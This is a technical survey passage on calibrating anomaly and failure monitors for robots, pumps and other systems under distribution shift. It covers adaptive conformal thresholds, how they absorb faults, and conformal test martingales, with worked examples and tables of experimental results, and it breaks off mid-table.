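Engineers can create likely shifts in advance and calibrate on the results, instead of correcting for a shift afterwards. *SAFECAST*, from August 2026, does this for robot policies that follow written instructions, building on the detector and functional band of *SAFE*. The researchers added distracting objects and clutter to the scene, reworded the instructions, or did both. They reran the policy under each change, since its actions might differ, and labelled the new episodes as successes or failures. They then used these episodes to train the detector, calibrate its threshold, or both.

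The simulated tests used the policies π0 and OpenVLA on an altered version of a standard benchmark. The real tests used π0 and a variant, π0-FAST, on a robot arm with new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting. The table compares *SAFE*, *SAFECAST* and a system that always raises an alarm. It reports F1, which combines detection rate and precision, and the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate. Both are averages over 30 random seeds, and F1 is also averaged over targets from 10% to 90%.

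| Test | F1, always alarm | F1, *SAFE* | F1, *SAFECAST* | Area, *SAFE* | Area, perturbed calibration only | Area, *SAFECAST* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| π0, real | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| π0-FAST, real | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Calibrating on perturbed episodes improved detection in every test, but for the real π0, both detectors had a lower F1 than the system that always raised an alarm. The areas under the curve cover only the false-alarm rates that the tested targets produced, so they are not comparable with ordinary areas, for which random guessing gives 0.5. Calibrating on perturbed episodes changes the thresholds but not the detector's scores. The gain in area must therefore come from a better-shaped band or a wider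 range of false-alarm rates, and the table cannot show which.

These figures measure detection quality, not whether the false-alarm rate stayed below its target. They also average over targets up to 90%, many of which no operator would choose. The researchers do not assume that perturbed and original episodes are exchangeable, and they state that the method does not restore the guarantee under arbitrary shifts.

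Calibrating on a mixture of conditions gives a guarantee for each condition, but a weaker one. The simulated π0 experiment had 45 original and 53 perturbed successes for calibration. Suppose we calibrate a constant threshold on the maxima of all 98 with a 10% target. The threshold is the 90th smallest maximum, so eight lie above it. A new perturbed episode raises a false alarm only if at most eight of the 53 perturbed maxima are as high as its own, which has probability at most 9/54, or 17%. For an original episode, the limit is 9/46, or 20%. The false-alarm rate therefore stays at or below 20% for any mix of the two conditions. To get 10% for any mix, we can calculate a separate threshold for each group and use the higher one. Neither guarantee covers new kinds of shift.

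### Weights learned during operation

Another option is to learn the weights from the data. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) does this for industrial signals and similar time series. A pretrained model forecasts the signal up to 15 steps ahead, and its errors are the scores. The method turns each new error into a weighted conformal p-value, with one weight for each time lag.

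If the weights are right and the signal is normal, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The method therefore adjusts the weights every ten steps to make the recent p-values more evenly spread. It also keeps the total weight high enough that p-values can be as low as 1%. On periodic signals, the learned weights are larger for past errors from the same part of the cycle. The final score is the median of the p-values from the 15 forecast distances.

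On seven collections of signals with labelled anomalies, the method had a false-alarm rate of 7.7 to 8.4%, depending on the forecasting model, compared with 10.7 to 12.0% for fixed conformal calibration. However, the researchers chose each threshold using the test labels, so these figures do not show whether either method would meet a target set in advance. A separate comparison of requested and actual rates is more relevant. At low targets, the learned weights generally kept the actual rate closer to the requested one, or below it, and their results varied least between collections.

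The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. Martinez Gil and colleagues rely on the bound of Barber and colleagues, which requires weights fixed beforehand. If the weights depend on the data, the bound depends on the distances between distributions conditional on those weights, which are unknown. Taking the median of the 15 p-values weakens the guarantee further, even for exchangeable data. The median is 1% or lower only if at least eight of the p-values are. The expected number of such p-values is at most 0.15, so the probability of eight or more is at most 0.15/8, or 1.9%, rather than 1%.

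The weights also adapt to faults. In the experiments, alarms began when the errors changed, then stopped as the weights adjusted to the anomalous signal. Martinez Gil and colleagues consider this an advantage because it reduces the number of alarms. But if a robot has started to fail repeatedly, this adaptation would hide the problem, as a sliding calibration window does.

### Shifts the guarantee should survive

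All these remedies aim to keep false alarms rare when conditions change, but a novelty monitor is meant to raise alarms when conditions change. The probability of an alarm under a new lamp is the false-alarm rate if episodes under that lamp count as normal, and the detection rate if they do not. A guarantee that keeps this probability low under every shift would therefore keep the detection rate low too. For example, under the total variation limit, a monitor with a 10% false-alarm rate raises alarms in at most 15% of episodes after a shift of 0.05, even if that shift is the one it should detect.

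The user therefore has to decide which shifts to tolerate, and the controller's behaviour is a better guide than the size of the change. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the policy π0 coped far better with changed lighting than with a changed camera. A false-alarm guarantee ought to cover successful episodes under the new lighting, but an alarm after the camera change is usually right. The shifts to tolerate can also differ between policies. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* counts a change in the block's colour as an anomaly because the researchers used it to make their policy fail, but the same alarm would be false for a policy trained on blocks of many colours.

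One way to avoid the decision is to monitor outcomes instead of scores. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) does this for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, with an alarm that tracks how often the system misses. In simulations where the scores shifted but the misses stayed the same, this alarm sounded in 0.3% of cases, while a test of whether the scores were still exchangeable sounded in 96.9%. A robot's outcome is usually known only when the episode ends, so outcome monitoring can warn about later episodes but not stop the current one.

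The monitor needs a score to stop a failing episode in time. The user has to decide which conditions the guarantee should cover and record successful episodes under each of them for the calibration set. These recordings also test the score. If successes under a new lamp score as high as failures after a camera change, a threshold that tolerates the lamp will miss the camera failures, and the monitor needs a different score.

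## Thresholds that adjust themselves during operation

Recording successes under every tolerated condition covers only the conditions someone anticipated. A self-adjusting threshold doesn't require anyone to list conditions in advance. It rises after each alarm and falls after each quiet step, which keeps the long-run alarm rate near the target however the scores change. Stocker and colleagues count this as one of four families of conformal forecasting methods, along with weighting, rotating blocks and refreshing the calibration data as EnbPI does. The other three either assume stationary data or have guarantees that include a penalty that grows with the shift. Self-adjustment avoids both limitations but gives a weaker guarantee.

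### The online quantile tracker

The simplest rule of this kind is the online quantile tracker, which Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) analyse in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*. Let e(t) be 1 if the monitor raises an alarm at step t and 0 if it stays quiet. The threshold q then follows the update

q(t+1) = q(t) + η × (e(t) − alpha),

where the gain η sets how far the threshold moves. Suppose the pump monitor computes 10 scores a second, with a 1% target and η = 0.05. An alarm raises the threshold by 0.0495 and a quiet step lowers it by 0.0005, so 99 quiet steps cancel one alarm. The threshold stays level only if one step in a hundred raises an alarm.

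To turn this into a proof, we add up the updates from step 1 to step T. The intermediate thresholds cancel, which leaves

q(T+1) − q(1) = η × (number of alarms − alpha × T).

Dividing by η × T and rearranging gives

number of alarms / T = alpha + (q(T+1) − q(1)) / (η × T).

If the threshold stays within a fixed range, the last term shrinks to zero as T grows, and the long-run alarm rate approaches alpha.

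If the scores are bounded, the threshold can leave their range by at most one update. When it is above the highest possible score, there are no alarms and it falls, and when it is below the lowest, every step raises an alarm and it rises. If the scores lie between m and M and the threshold starts in that range, the alarm rate over T steps differs from alpha by at most (M − m + η)/(ηT). For pump scores between 0 and 20, this bound is 1.1 percentage points after an hour and 0.05 points after a day. The user doesn't need to know the range to run the tracker.

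The proof contains no probabilities, so it holds for correlated, drifting or even deliberately chosen scores.

### Adaptive conformal inference

The idea goes back to Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Their method adjusts the rate used to compute the threshold instead of the threshold itself. At step t the threshold is the 1 − a(t) quantile of the recorded scores, and

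a(t+1) = a(t) + γ × (alpha − e(t)).

An alarm lowers a(t), which moves the threshold to a higher quantile. The long-run guarantee follows from the same cancellation, and it doesn't require bounded scores because a(t) always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. With a 1% target and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, the alarm rate is within 0.55 percentage points of the target after an hour.

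When a(t) is negative, the threshold is infinite. Starting from a(t) = 1%, three alarms in a row lower a(t) to −0.485%, and it takes 97 quiet steps to return to zero, so the pump monitor could not raise an alarm for almost ten seconds, however high the scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues saw an equivalent problem in forecasts of Amazon's share price. With a large step size, adaptive conformal inference kept its error rate close to the target by frequently returning infinitely wide intervals. The quantile tracker also stayed close to the target, with much milder corrections.

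Gibbs and Candès tested their method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a target error rate of 10%. They show that a fixed level clearly failed for four of them, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's error rate, averaged over two-year windows, varied no more than it would if errors were independent. The method also performed well on the other eight stocks.

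A large step size lets the threshold follow shifts quickly but makes it fluctuate, while a very small one leaves it nearly fixed. In a simplified model, Gibbs and Candès find that the best step size grows with the square root of the speed of the shift, but that speed is rarely known in advance.

### Conformal PID control

Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the tracker using the design of a PID controller, the standard feedback controller in industry. The tracker is the proportional part (P), which reacts to the latest error. The integral part (I) reacts to all errors so far, and its correction becomes extremely steep once the excess of alarms is large. This steep correction extends the long-run guarantee to unbounded scores. A second model, called a scorecaster, replaces the usual derivative part (D) and predicts where the threshold should be next.

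The researchers tested the full method on four-week forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, with a 20% target error rate. During ten weeks of the winter wave of 2020–21, the official forecast's intervals missed the true count eight times. The corrected intervals missed it three times, because the scorecaster had learned from errors in other states. A scorecaster only adds noise if the scores have no predictable pattern. On the pump, it could predict a daily cycle in the normal scores, but it could also learn the trend of a developing fault and raise the threshold in advance.

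With other methods, the user does not have to choose gains. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several PID controllers with different settings. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) treats the problem as gambling and needs no step size.

### What a long-run rate leaves open

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream, not for any single step. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that guaranteeing each step with no assumptions about the data would require infinitely wide intervals. A monitor with such intervals would never raise an alarm.

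Alarms can arrive in bursts. Suppose a disturbance keeps the pump's scores above the threshold for 100 steps, or ten seconds. The threshold rises by 4.95 and then needs 9,900 quiet steps, or 16.5 minutes, to come back down. The alarm rate over the whole period is exactly 1%, but a real fault during those 16.5 minutes would have to produce much higher scores than usual to raise an alarm.

For the same reason, a 1% long-run rate over time steps does not limit the share of sorting episodes with an alarm. To control that share, we can hold the threshold constant during each episode and update the tracker once at the end, setting e to 1 if any step raised an alarm and 0 otherwise. The share of episodes with an alarm then approaches alpha. This share includes correct alarms, so a low target also limits how many failures the monitor can catch, as it does when the calibration set contains failures.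 Updating only after successful episodes would avoid this, but when an alarm stops the arm, we can't tell whether the episode would have succeeded.

### Feedback from outcomes

In forecasting, the true value eventually arrives, so e(t) records a mistake and the update controls how often the method is wrong. For most monitors, e(t) records only that a score crossed the threshold, so the update controls how often alarms occur, whether they are true or false. Even on a healthy pump, such a tracker lowers the threshold until 1% of steps raise an alarm. The monitor of Martinez Gil and colleagues has similar feedback because it adapts to its own past scores, which they assume are "ideally non-anomalous".

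Some systems fall between these two cases because they observe outcomes late or only occasionally. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) updates the threshold when the outcome arrives, several steps after the prediction. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), a robot receives an expert's corrections only intermittently and asks for more when the expert's behaviour seems to have changed.

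The hardest case is a system that never learns whether its own decisions were right. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) let such a system either make a prediction or ask for the true answer in each round, but not both. Their example is language-model safety, where a lightweight monitor handles most inputs and passes some to a human. Their method asks in randomly chosen rounds and uses the answers to estimate how every candidate threshold would have performed. Over T rounds it asks in a fraction T^(−1/3) of them, which is 10% of a thousand rounds or 1% of a million. The shortfall from the target shrinks at the same rate. An operator who lets the robot continue after a few randomly chosen alarms obtains similar information.

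### A monitor that checks its own predictions

In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that observes outcomes. They tested it on two simulated cars with learned controllers, one that steers through a square of hallways using 21 laser distance readings and one that drives on a two-lane track among other vehicles.

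At each step, a neural network predicts the car's next five states from the last five. The monitor computes the predicted safety margin, which is the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle minus the required minimum distance. It raises an alarm if this margin is smaller than an allowance C. Five steps later, the monitor can compute the true margin. If the predicted margin exceeded the true margin by more than C, the step counts as an error. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts C toward a 10% error rate, using a step size of 0.005.

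In unfamiliar conditions the predictions get worse, C grows, and the monitor raises more false alarms. Lin and colleagues counter this with incremental learning. The system saves the stretches of driving that it predicted badly, groups similar ones and trains an additional predictor on each group. At runtime it uses the predictor whose training data best match the car's recent movement. The system also keeps the original predictor, so it retains what it learned first.

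The table shows averages over ten trials. The warning time is the number of steps between the alarm and the violation, with a maximum of five.

| Condition | Threshold | Violations caught | Alarms that were correct | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five laser readings missing | Fixed conformal | 56% | 85% | 3.1 |
| | Adaptive | 56% | 92% | 3.1 |
| | Adaptive, with incremental learning | 94% | 76% | 4.8 |
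| Strong noise in laser readings | Fixed conformal | 90% | 79% | 4.5 |
| | Adaptive | 96% | 61% | 4.8 |
| | Adaptive, with incremental learning | 98% | 79% | 4.9 |
| Up to five other vehicles | Fixed conformal | 90% | 67% | 4.5 |
| | Adaptive | 97% | 54% | 4.9 |
| | Adaptive, with incremental learning | 98% | 59% | 4.9 |

With laser noise or extra vehicles, the adaptive threshold caught more violations but also raised more false alarms, and incremental learning recovered some of the lost precision. With missing readings, the adaptive threshold caught no more violations than the fixed one. Nearly all the improvement came from the better predictor. Lin and colleagues also tried the method that calibrates for a declared amount of shift. The estimated shifts exceeded the 10% target in every unfamiliar condition, so that method could not provide a guarantee.

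The guarantee for the adaptive threshold concerns errors in the predicted margin. Every missed violation is such an error, so in the long run the monitor misses violations in at most 10% of all steps. But if a violation lies ahead in only 2% of steps, the monitor could miss all of them and still satisfy the bound. Over a single run of 200 steps, the bound permits an error rate of up to 20.5%. The guarantee therefore does not imply the high detection rates in the table, which are experimental results.

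The monitor received the exact positions of the car and all obstacles. The experiments did not test a response to its alarms. If an alarm triggered the brakes, the true margin five steps later would usually be larger than the predicted one. The update would count the prediction as safe and reduce C, so each successful intervention would make the monitor slightly less cautious.

### How a tracker absorbs a fault

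For monitors without outcomes, the mechanism that keeps the alarm rate on target has a more serious drawback, because the tracker also adjusts to faults. In *The Price of Self-Calibration*, Atarmla (2026) calculates exactly how many alarms a fault can cause before the tracker has adjusted to it.

If a lasting fault raises every score by d, the threshold eventually settles about d above where the same scores would have put it without the fault. The threshold's total movement equals η times the number of alarms in excess of the target rate α, so the fault causes about d/η extra alarms. Atarmla proves that this count is correct to within one alarm, whatever the target rate, the noise distribution or the duration of the fault. Once the threshold has settled, the alarm rate returns to α although the fault is still there.

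With η = 0.05 and d = 1, the fault causes 20 extra alarms. If normal pump scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 of the 20 arrive within the first 70 seconds, on top of the 7 that would be normal in that time. An attentive operator would probably notice, but someone who checked the alarm rate an hour later would find nothing unusual.

A slow fault is harder to notice. Suppose the scores rise by c at each step. To keep up, the threshold must also rise by c per step on average. Its average rise is η × (alarm rate − alpha), so

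alarm rate = alpha + c/η.

For c = 0.0002 and η = 0.05, the second term is 0.004, so a 1% rate becomes 1.4%. The rate stays at 1.4% however far the scores have risen. The next table compares the tracker with a fixed threshold that has a 1% rate on the normal pump.

| One hour of operation | Alarm steps, fixed threshold | Alarm steps, tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 360 | 360 |
| Scores jump by 1 at the start | 3,300 | 380 |
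| Scores rise by 0.0002 per step | 24,400 | 500 |

By the end of the third case, the scores are 7.2 standard deviations above normal. A rise of 0.0495 per step would be too fast for the tracker to follow, and nearly every step would then raise an alarm.

Atarmla's simulations agree with the formulas. With a 10% target and η = 0.05, jumps of 0.5 to 3 caused exactly the predicted number of extra alarms (10 to 60) in all 50 repetitions. Slopes from 0.0005 to 0.008 raised the alarm rate to between 11% and 26%, as predicted. In one illustration, the alarm rate rose to 26% after a jump of four standard deviations but never exceeded 14% during a slow rise of eight standard deviations.

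Gains that suit forecasting can make the tracker absorb a fault much faster. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set the gain η to a tenth of the highest recent score. If that score is 4, η is 0.4, and a jump of 1 in the scores causes only two or three extra alarms. A fault that raises the highest score also raises the gain, so the tracker absorbs it even faster.

### Faults that resemble tolerated drift

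Atarmla proves a limit on how well any rule can follow harmless drift while still reporting faults.

Suppose the pump's normal scores may drift up or down by at most v per step, for example with the temperature of the room. We require that the probability of a false alarm stays at or below alpha for every such drift. Now consider two situations:

1. The pump is healthy, and the room warms up so that the scores rise by v per step.
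2. The room cools down, which lowers the scores by v per step, while a fault raises them by 2v per step.

The scores have the same distribution in both situations, because they rise by v per step with the same random noise. Any rule that uses only the scores therefore raises an alarm with the same probability in both. In the first situation this probability is at most alpha, so in the second the fault goes undetected with probability at least 1 − alpha.

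The same argument covers any fault that equals the difference between two tolerated drifts. If tolerated drifts change the scores by at most v per step, these are all the faults that change the scores by at most 2v per step, however large they eventually become. The argument also holds for longer recordings and for tests that accumulate evidence, such as conformal test martingales.

This is a worst-case result, as Atarmla points out. A fault with a speed between v and 2v stays hidden only if harmless drift moves the other way, but a fault slower than v stays hidden even if nothing else changes, because harmless drift could look the same. The argument also depends on the monitor having only the scores. With a thermometer in the pump room, the monitor could distinguish the fault from harmless drift caused by temperature, and the user would have to tolerate only the drift that temperature does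 not explain.

The theorem assumes that the user regards such drift as normal, but the tracker adjusts to any drift that is slow compared with its gain, including drift the user would have wanted to know about.

### Drifting sensors in simulated robots

Atarmla relates these results to Hong's (2026) experiments in *The Boiling Frog Threshold* on reinforcement-learning agents whose sensors drift gradually. Hong trained controllers for four simulated walking robots and a model that predicts each robot's next sensor readings. The score is the model's squared prediction error. After 300 normal steps, an error in the velocity readings grew by ε at every step until the episode ended, at step 1,000 at the latest. Hong ran 80 episodes per condition, with 16 values of ε and three types of detector.

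As ε increased, the detection rate rose from nearly 0 to nearly 100% over a narrow range. For the cheetah-like robot, the midpoint of this rise lay between 0.0003 and 0.004, depending on the settings of the main detector. Models with more or fewer parameters gave almost the same curves.

The one-legged hopper often fell before any detector reacted. At ε = 0.05, it fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of new data. The hopper is unstable and fell in about half of the episodes even with almost no drift.

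Atarmla attributes the sharp threshold and the undetected falls to the tracker absorbing slow change. This explanation does not fit Hong's detectors, which compare the scores with a fixed baseline from the first 300 steps. They missed falls because the score responded too weakly or too late. A fixed threshold alone therefore does not protect against gradual faults. The hopper would need a score that reacts within a few steps.

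Hong also reports that no detector caught periodic drift of any strength, and concludes that such drift does not show up in the prediction error. The comparison with steadily growing drift is uneven, because at ε = 0.01 the periodic error never exceeds 0.01, while the growing one reaches 7 by the end of the episode. The detectors may have missed the periodic drift mostly because the disturbance was so small.

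### Ways to limit absorption

A smaller gain makes faults more visible, but the threshold adapts more slowly to harmless changes. The table uses the pump example with a 1% target. The last column gives the time after which the alarm rate is guaranteed to be within 0.5 percentage points of the target, for scores between 0 and 20.

| Gain η | Extra alarms after a jump of 1 | Alarm rate during a rise of 0.0002 per step | Time until the guarantee is that tight |
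|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.04% | 14 minutes |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.4% | 2.2 hours |
| 0.005 | 200 | 5% | 22 hours |
| 0.0005 | 2,000 | 41% | 9 days |

The extra alarms are useful if a fault caused the jump, but a nuisance if someone has only moved the pump to a noisier room. No gain is right for both cases, but a small one suits machines whose legitimate changes are rare and slow.

**A fixed second threshold** limits how high the tracker can rise. Suppose the engineers know that changes in load and temperature never raise the pump's scores by more than 2. They cap the tracker at 2 above its calibrated value. During the slow rise of 0.0002 per step, the tracker reaches this cap after about 18 minutes. The alarm rate then climbs, and after 36 minutes half of all steps raise an alarm.

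With the ceiling, the long-run guarantee no longer holds for legitimate changes larger than 2. Atarmla objects that testing against a fixed reference assumes every shift is abnormal. A ceiling assumes this only of shifts beyond a stated size, and engineers can often judge how large a harmless shift could be better than how fast it would happen. The theorem also doesn't apply to large faults when there is a ceiling. If tolerated drifts add between 0 and 2 to the scores, any two of them differ by at most 2, so a fault larger than 2 cannot be mistaken for the difference between them.

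The third remedy is to raise an alarm when the threshold itself moves. After the jump of 1, the alarm rate soon returns to 1%, but the threshold stays 1 higher for as long as the fault lasts. On the normal pump, the threshold fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the change remains obvious hours later.

To detect a slow rise, the operator can compare the current threshold with its value some minutes earlier. This is equivalent to counting alarms, because the excess of alarms in a window equals the change in the threshold divided by η. The count varies less than it would if alarms were independent, since each alarm raises the threshold and makes the next one less likely. According to Atarmla's formula, a normal window of 3,400 steps, just under six minutes, contains 34 alarms with a standard deviation of 2.7. The slow rise adds 13.6 alarms, or five standard deviations. If we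 treated the alarms as independent, the standard deviation would be 5.8 and the same excess would be only 2.3 standard deviations.

Atarmla tested both calculations with a 10% target and windows of 800 steps. Neither raised a false alarm in 40 normal runs of 60,000 steps. For drifts that raised the alarm rate by 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 percentage points, the correct calculation detected every drift, while the calculation for independent alarms detected 0%, 12% and 97%, respectively.

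The formulas assume independent scores. Correlated scores make the threshold fluctuate more, so the user should measure its normal movement on a long recording from the healthy pump. Movement beyond that range shows only that the scores have changed, and the cause may be harmless wear. It is a reason to inspect the pump rather than to shut it down. If the inspection finds a fault, the operator should return the threshold to its calibrated value after the repair. Otherwise the threshold would fall by only 0.0005 per quiet step, taking more than three minutes to come down by 1 and at least 24 minutes to undo an hour of the slow rise.

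## Alarms that accumulate evidence over time

The pump's operator can notice a slow rise by counting recent alarms, which is a simple way to add up weak evidence. A conformal test martingale does this more systematically. It treats each score as a bet against normal operation and raises an alarm once the accumulated winnings are large. The method limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the machine runs. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman introduced it in 2003.

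### Betting against normal operation

The monitor starts with an imaginary capital of 1. At each step it computes a conformal p-value p, which is small when the score is unusually high, and multiplies its capital by

0.5 × p^(−0.5).

It raises an alarm when the capital reaches 1/alpha.

| p-value | Capital is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 2.24 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 |
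| 1 | 0.5 |

With alpha at 0.01, the alarm level is 100. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row multiply the capital by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, so a monitor that started with a capital of 1 raises an alarm. Eleven p-values of 0.1 in a row multiply it by 154 and also raise an alarm, although none of them alone would trigger one under a 1% threshold.

The bet must be fair, meaning that the multiplier averages 1 under normal conditions. If normal p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the multiplier 0.5 × p^(−0.5) is fair because it integrates to 1 over that range. According to *Betting on Moments* (2026), any non-negative function that integrates to 1 will do, and the monitor may choose a new one at each step based on earlier p-values. With fair bets, the expected capital after the next step equals the current capital, a property that makes it a martingale.

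### Why false alarms stay rare forever

The bound comes from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. To derive it, we assume the machine is healthy, fix any number of steps N, and have the monitor stop betting once its capital reaches 1/alpha, so that its capital stays constant from then on.

1. Every bet is fair, and stopping changes nothing afterwards, so the average capital at step N over all possible runs is still 1.
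2. In every run with an alarm by step N, the capital at step N is at least 1/alpha.
3. In all other runs, the capital is at least 0.

The average is therefore at least P(alarm by step N) × 1/alpha. Since the average is 1, the probability of an alarm by step N is at most alpha. This bound does not depend on N, so it also holds for an infinitely long run.

This proof requires each bet to be fair given everything that happened before, so the p-values must be uniform and independent. If a low p-value made the next one more likely to be low, the monitor's bets could make money on average even when the machine is healthy.

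### Ranking each score among all earlier ones

We get independent p-values by ranking each new score among all the scores so far:

p_t = (number of earlier scores above the new one + u) / t,

where u is a random number between 0 and 1 that fills the gaps between ranks. If the scores are exchangeable, the newest of t scores is equally likely to take any of the t ranks, whatever the order of the earlier ones. The earlier p-values depend only on that order, so they carry no information about the new one.

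Because the behaviour of these p-values is fully known, we can simulate the monitor's capital under normal operation by drawing uniform random numbers. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) uses such simulations to calibrate the alarm level instead of using 1/alpha.

Online ranking has the same drawback as sliding calibration windows, because faulty scores join the comparison set once a fault begins. Suppose a fault begins after only five normal scores, and every later score is higher than those five. The first faulty score has a p-value below 1/6. The tenth is also ranked against the nine earlier faulty scores, so its p-value averages 1/3. The capital typically peaks at about 8 after ten steps and then shrinks, so the monitor will probably never detect this fault.

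After long normal operation the problem mostly disappears. With 1,000 normal scores, the capital typically grows for the first 2,100 steps of the same fault, which is long enough to raise an alarm. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) explains why by showing that, if a change comes after T normal scores, the post-change scores can move the p-value at step L after the change by at most L/(T + L). One second into a fault that follows an hour of normal operation, this limit is less than 0.03 percentage points.

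### One calibration set for every step

Comparing every new score with one fixed calibration set avoids this contamination, but it makes the p-values dependent. If the calibration scores happen to be low, all later p-values tend to be too small. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the dependence is always positive.

This effect can greatly increase a martingale's false-alarm probability. With 19 calibration scores and the bet above, about 5% of possible calibration sets make the capital grow in the long run on normal scores, and for those sets a false alarm is eventually certain. The probability of ever raising one is therefore at least 5%, against a target of 1%. With nine calibration scores, it is at least 10%. A monitor that learns its bets from past p-values does even worse, because over time it detects the small difference between the calibration set and the true distribution of normal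 scores.

Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, repair this by charging a fee for every bet. Their monitor bets on whether p will lie above or below 0.5, and it multiplies the capital by

1 + η × (p − 0.5) − |η| × ε,

apart from a scaling constant. Here η is the size and direction of the bet, and ε is the largest error that the calibration set's ranks are likely to have. The usual formula for ε is √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of calibration scores and δ is the accepted probability of a larger error. A healthy machine then yields no expected profit, because the fee covers any error up to ε.

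The correction for limited calibration data also hides small faults. With δ at 10%, ε is 0.039 for 1,000 calibration scores and 0.12 for 100. If the scores are normally distributed, a fault must raise their mean by about 0.14 standard deviations with 1,000 scores, or 0.44 with 100, before the monitor's evidence can be expected to grow. On photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage, Shaer and colleagues' monitor was faster than online ranking once it had at least 500 reference images.

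With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most alpha. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, point out that the overall bound is weaker. It is 14.5% at the settings Shaer and colleagues used in simulations, 5% for alpha and 10% for δ. Kuang and Xia also found that ties between scores can break the method. When scores could take only two values, the released code raised an alarm in all 5,000 runs, none of which contained a shift, so a monitor with heavily rounded scores needs random tie-breaking.

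Kuang and Xia leave the p-values dependent and calculate the dependence exactly. The n calibration scores divide the number line into n + 1 gaps. Before any new score arrives, each gap is equally likely to receive it. After t − 1 new scores, of which N_j fell into gap j, the next one falls there with probability

(1 + N_j) / (n + t).

If several new scores have already fallen in the same gap between neighboring calibration scores, or above the largest one, that region is probably wide, so the next score is more likely to fall there too. With 19 calibration scores, the chance that the first new score exceeds all of them is 1/20. If three of the first 20 new scores do so, the chance for the next one rises to 4/40, or 10%. A bet that is fair under these updated probabilities gives a true martingale, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most alpha, averaged over calibration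 sets.

This matters most for small calibration sets. Kuang and Xia tested the methods on damaged photographs, using an image classifier's uncertainty as the score. The table shows how many damaged images each method needed to detect the damage in 80% of trials.

| Undamaged images for calibration | Exact rank probabilities | Online ranking | Bet with a fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | more than 5,000 |
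| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

They also prove a limit on detection for every method whose false-alarm bound holds for any distribution. Such a method can eventually learn the current distribution of scores from an endless stream, but it can learn what normal scores look like only from a small calibration set. With ten calibration scores and a 1% false-alarm target, no such method can have more than an 80% chance of detecting a one-standard-deviation shift in a bell curve, however long it runs. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the limit is 23%.

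### Faults that begin after a long normal period

A fair bet keeps the average capital at 1 only because the capital grows very large in a few lucky runs. In a typical healthy run it shrinks. With the bet above, it falls by about 18% per step, so after an hour at 10 steps per second it is about 10^-3000. The capital has to recover all of this loss before the monitor can report a fault.

Shaer and colleagues reduce the loss by placing no bet when η is small, but this only slows the decline. In simulations in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026), their method took a median of 24 steps to detect a shift of one standard deviation at the start of the run, and 216 steps when the shift came after 4,000 normal steps.

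Liu and colleagues solve the problem by dividing the initial capital among many bettors, each of whom starts at a different step. A bettor who starts just after the fault has lost nothing. The shares add up to 1, so Ville's inequality still applies to the total. The share for a start at step s is roughly 0.69/(s × (ln s)²), which falls slowly enough to leave something for late starts. After an hour the share is about one part in 5.7 million, but the winnings from a clear fault make up for this within seconds. After 8,000 undamaged photographs, this monitor needed a median of 51 damaged ones to raise an alarm, compared with 245 for the method of Shaer and colleagues.

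A monitor that bounds its probability of ever raising a false alarm cannot avoid the logarithmic growth in delay that Saha and Ramdas described. Liu and colleagues prove that this is true even if the monitor knows the normal and faulty distributions exactly.

Restarted procedures escape this growth by giving up that bound. Two classical ones translate directly into betting:

- **CUSUM** tops the capital up to 1 whenever it has fallen below 1, and then places the next bet.
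- **Shiryaev-Roberts** adds a fresh unit of capital before every bet.

CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts both raise an alarm when the capital reaches a level A, and both guarantee an average time to a false alarm of at least A steps. After t steps, the Shiryaev-Roberts monitor has put in t units, and fair bets do not change their expected value. The expected capital at the alarm therefore equals the expected number of steps until the alarm. Since the capital is then at least A, so is the expected number of steps. The CUSUM capital is never larger than the Shiryaev-Roberts capital, so its alarm comes no sooner.

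The next table compares the approaches for a fault that raises normally distributed scores by two standard deviations. It uses the bet 0.5 × p^(−0.5), exact p-values and 10 independent scores a second. The delays come from the average growth of the logarithm of the capital. The CUSUM level of 288,000 limits false alarms to an average of at most one per eight-hour shift.

| Normal operation before the fault | One capital, alarm at 100 | Capital divided among starts, alarm at 100 | CUSUM, alarm at 288,000 |
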